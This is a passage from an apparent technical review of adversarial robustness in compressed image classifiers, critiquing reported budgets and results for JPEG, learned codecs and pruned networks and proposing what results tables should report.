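FGSM and PGD used a perturbation budget of ε = 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet rows don't include a budget, and neither do the AutoAttack rows for any dataset. AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should rarely be higher than under plain PGD at the same budget. It was higher on the CIFAR datasets, probably because AutoAttack used a smaller budget.

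The images' peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when an image has changed less, supports this. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is 10^(−PSNR/20). The PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 28.68 for PGD and 32.24 for AutoAttack, which correspond to changes of about 9/255 and 6/255.

Evans and colleagues write that budgets were identical with and without compression, but the PSNR values are also inconsistent with this. Plain FGSM changed images by about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 48/255 on ImageNet, while FGSM after JPEG changed them by about 8/255 and 7/255. An oversized FGSM step can be less effective than a small one, so the difference in ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet (15.45% under plain FGSM, 1.47% after JPEG) may be due more to the step size than to JPEG.

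A separate test on CIFAR-100 varied ε and used the same stated value for both orders. The network was again ResNet-18.

| ε | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gap under FGSM here is 0.7 to 3.9 points, compared with 15 points in the headline result. The main CIFAR-100 table lists the same 10.03% under ε = 0.03, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

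Even the smaller gap may come from JPEG itself rather than from amplification, because JPEG lowers accuracy without any attack. A loss of about 4 points at this quality setting could account for the whole gap. Evans and colleagues tabulate accuracy after JPEG alone only for ImageNet, where ResNet-18 fell from 67.28% to 54.67%. Their default JPEG quality was 25 for that measurement and 55 for the attacks, so the drop probably overstates how much accuracy JPEG alone removed in the attack experiments.

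Evans and colleagues' theory also has gaps. They divide the margin by Lipschitz constants and treat the result as an upper limit on the network's robustness, but it is a guaranteed minimum. They also mapped the surroundings of 100 images and found that stronger compression shrank the region with the correct label. They perturbed each image before compressing it, the same order in which they found JPEG to be protective.

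### Attackers who know about the codec

The 45.86% for FGSM followed by JPEG applies to an attacker who does not know that JPEG is used. Räber and colleagues tested attackers who do know. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under 10-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are learned codecs, and CRDR was set to produce realistic images. In the last column, the attacker uses BPDA, with gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec.

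| Codec | Clean | Attack ignores the codec | Codec's own gradients | Imitation's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 0.02% |
| CRDR | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 26.64% |

JPEG looks excellent as a defence in the second column of figures but worthless in the last. Hyperprior clearly masks gradients, because the attack did about as well when Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random noise.

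CRDR withstood both kinds of adaptive attack better, and Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstruction gives real robustness. But a 10-step attack overstates that robustness. On a subset of 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy at 8/255 fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 6.46% after 400. The version tuned for less realism had 1.52% after 400 steps, so realism still seems to help, though much less than it appeared to after 10 steps. Adding CRDR to 11 leading networks from RobustBench, which were already robust, lowered the accuracy of every one.

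### Where worst-case accuracy stands in 2026

The CIFAR figures in the table come from the RobustBench leaderboards in early April 2026. The ImageNet figure comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 images, so the figure has a sampling error of about 3 points. All three budgets use the maximum norm.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack or stronger |
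|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Evans and colleagues report an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.72% on CIFAR-100 for their version of a method called CoFAT, which is higher than that of the leaderboard's top network. The two clean accuracies are identical to two decimal places, so the reported figures need checking before anyone treats the result as a record.

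These figures are still upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, but so far only with a large loss of accuracy. One five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so its worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

The leading networks are large, and the top two on CIFAR were trained on 300 million and 50 million synthetic images. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also links recent progress to extra data on CIFAR-10 and to bigger networks on ImageNet. A compressed network should therefore be compared with an uncompressed one of the same design and training, not with the top-ranked networks.

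RobustBench marks two CIFAR-10 entries as compressed. HYDRA's pruned WideResNet-28-10 has 88.98% clean accuracy and 57.14% under AutoAttack, and a ResNet-18 pruned by dynamic network rewiring has 87.32% and 40.41%. An uncompressed WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, the latter about 2 points above HYDRA's. The best uncompressed WideResNet-28-10 has 67.73% under AutoAttack, so better training has raised attacked accuracy by more than pruning appears to have lowered it.

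There is less evidence for other compression methods and for the other datasets. Neither of the two entries marked as compressed is quantized or factorized, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard has no such entries. Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized CIFAR-100 networks were not adversarially trained, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks were not robust enough to show the effect of compression. On ImageNet, the S2AP experiments report AutoAttack results for pruned networks, but their stated attack budget is doubtful. The low-rank transformers have FGSM results, but at attack budgets that are hard to convert.

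### What a results table should contain

A reader can compare two rows, or two papers, only if the table or its caption gives at least the following:

- The dataset, the number of test images and how the researchers chose them, and the resolution at which the attack acts.
- The kind and amount of compression. For pruning, this means the share of weights removed and whether they were single weights or filters. For quantization, it means the bits for weights and for activations, and any layers left at full precision.
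- Clean accuracy and attacked accuracy for both the compressed network and the original, as shares of all test images. The original should have had the same extra training as the compressed network.
- The norm, and ε as a fraction of 255.
- FGSM accuracy beside AutoAttack accuracy, or PGD accuracy with the number of steps, the step size and the number of random starts.
- The network that supplied the gradients, and how they passed through any rounding.
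- For networks that round activations or binarize weights, the result of an attack that does not use the network's own gradients.
- The spread over several training runs.
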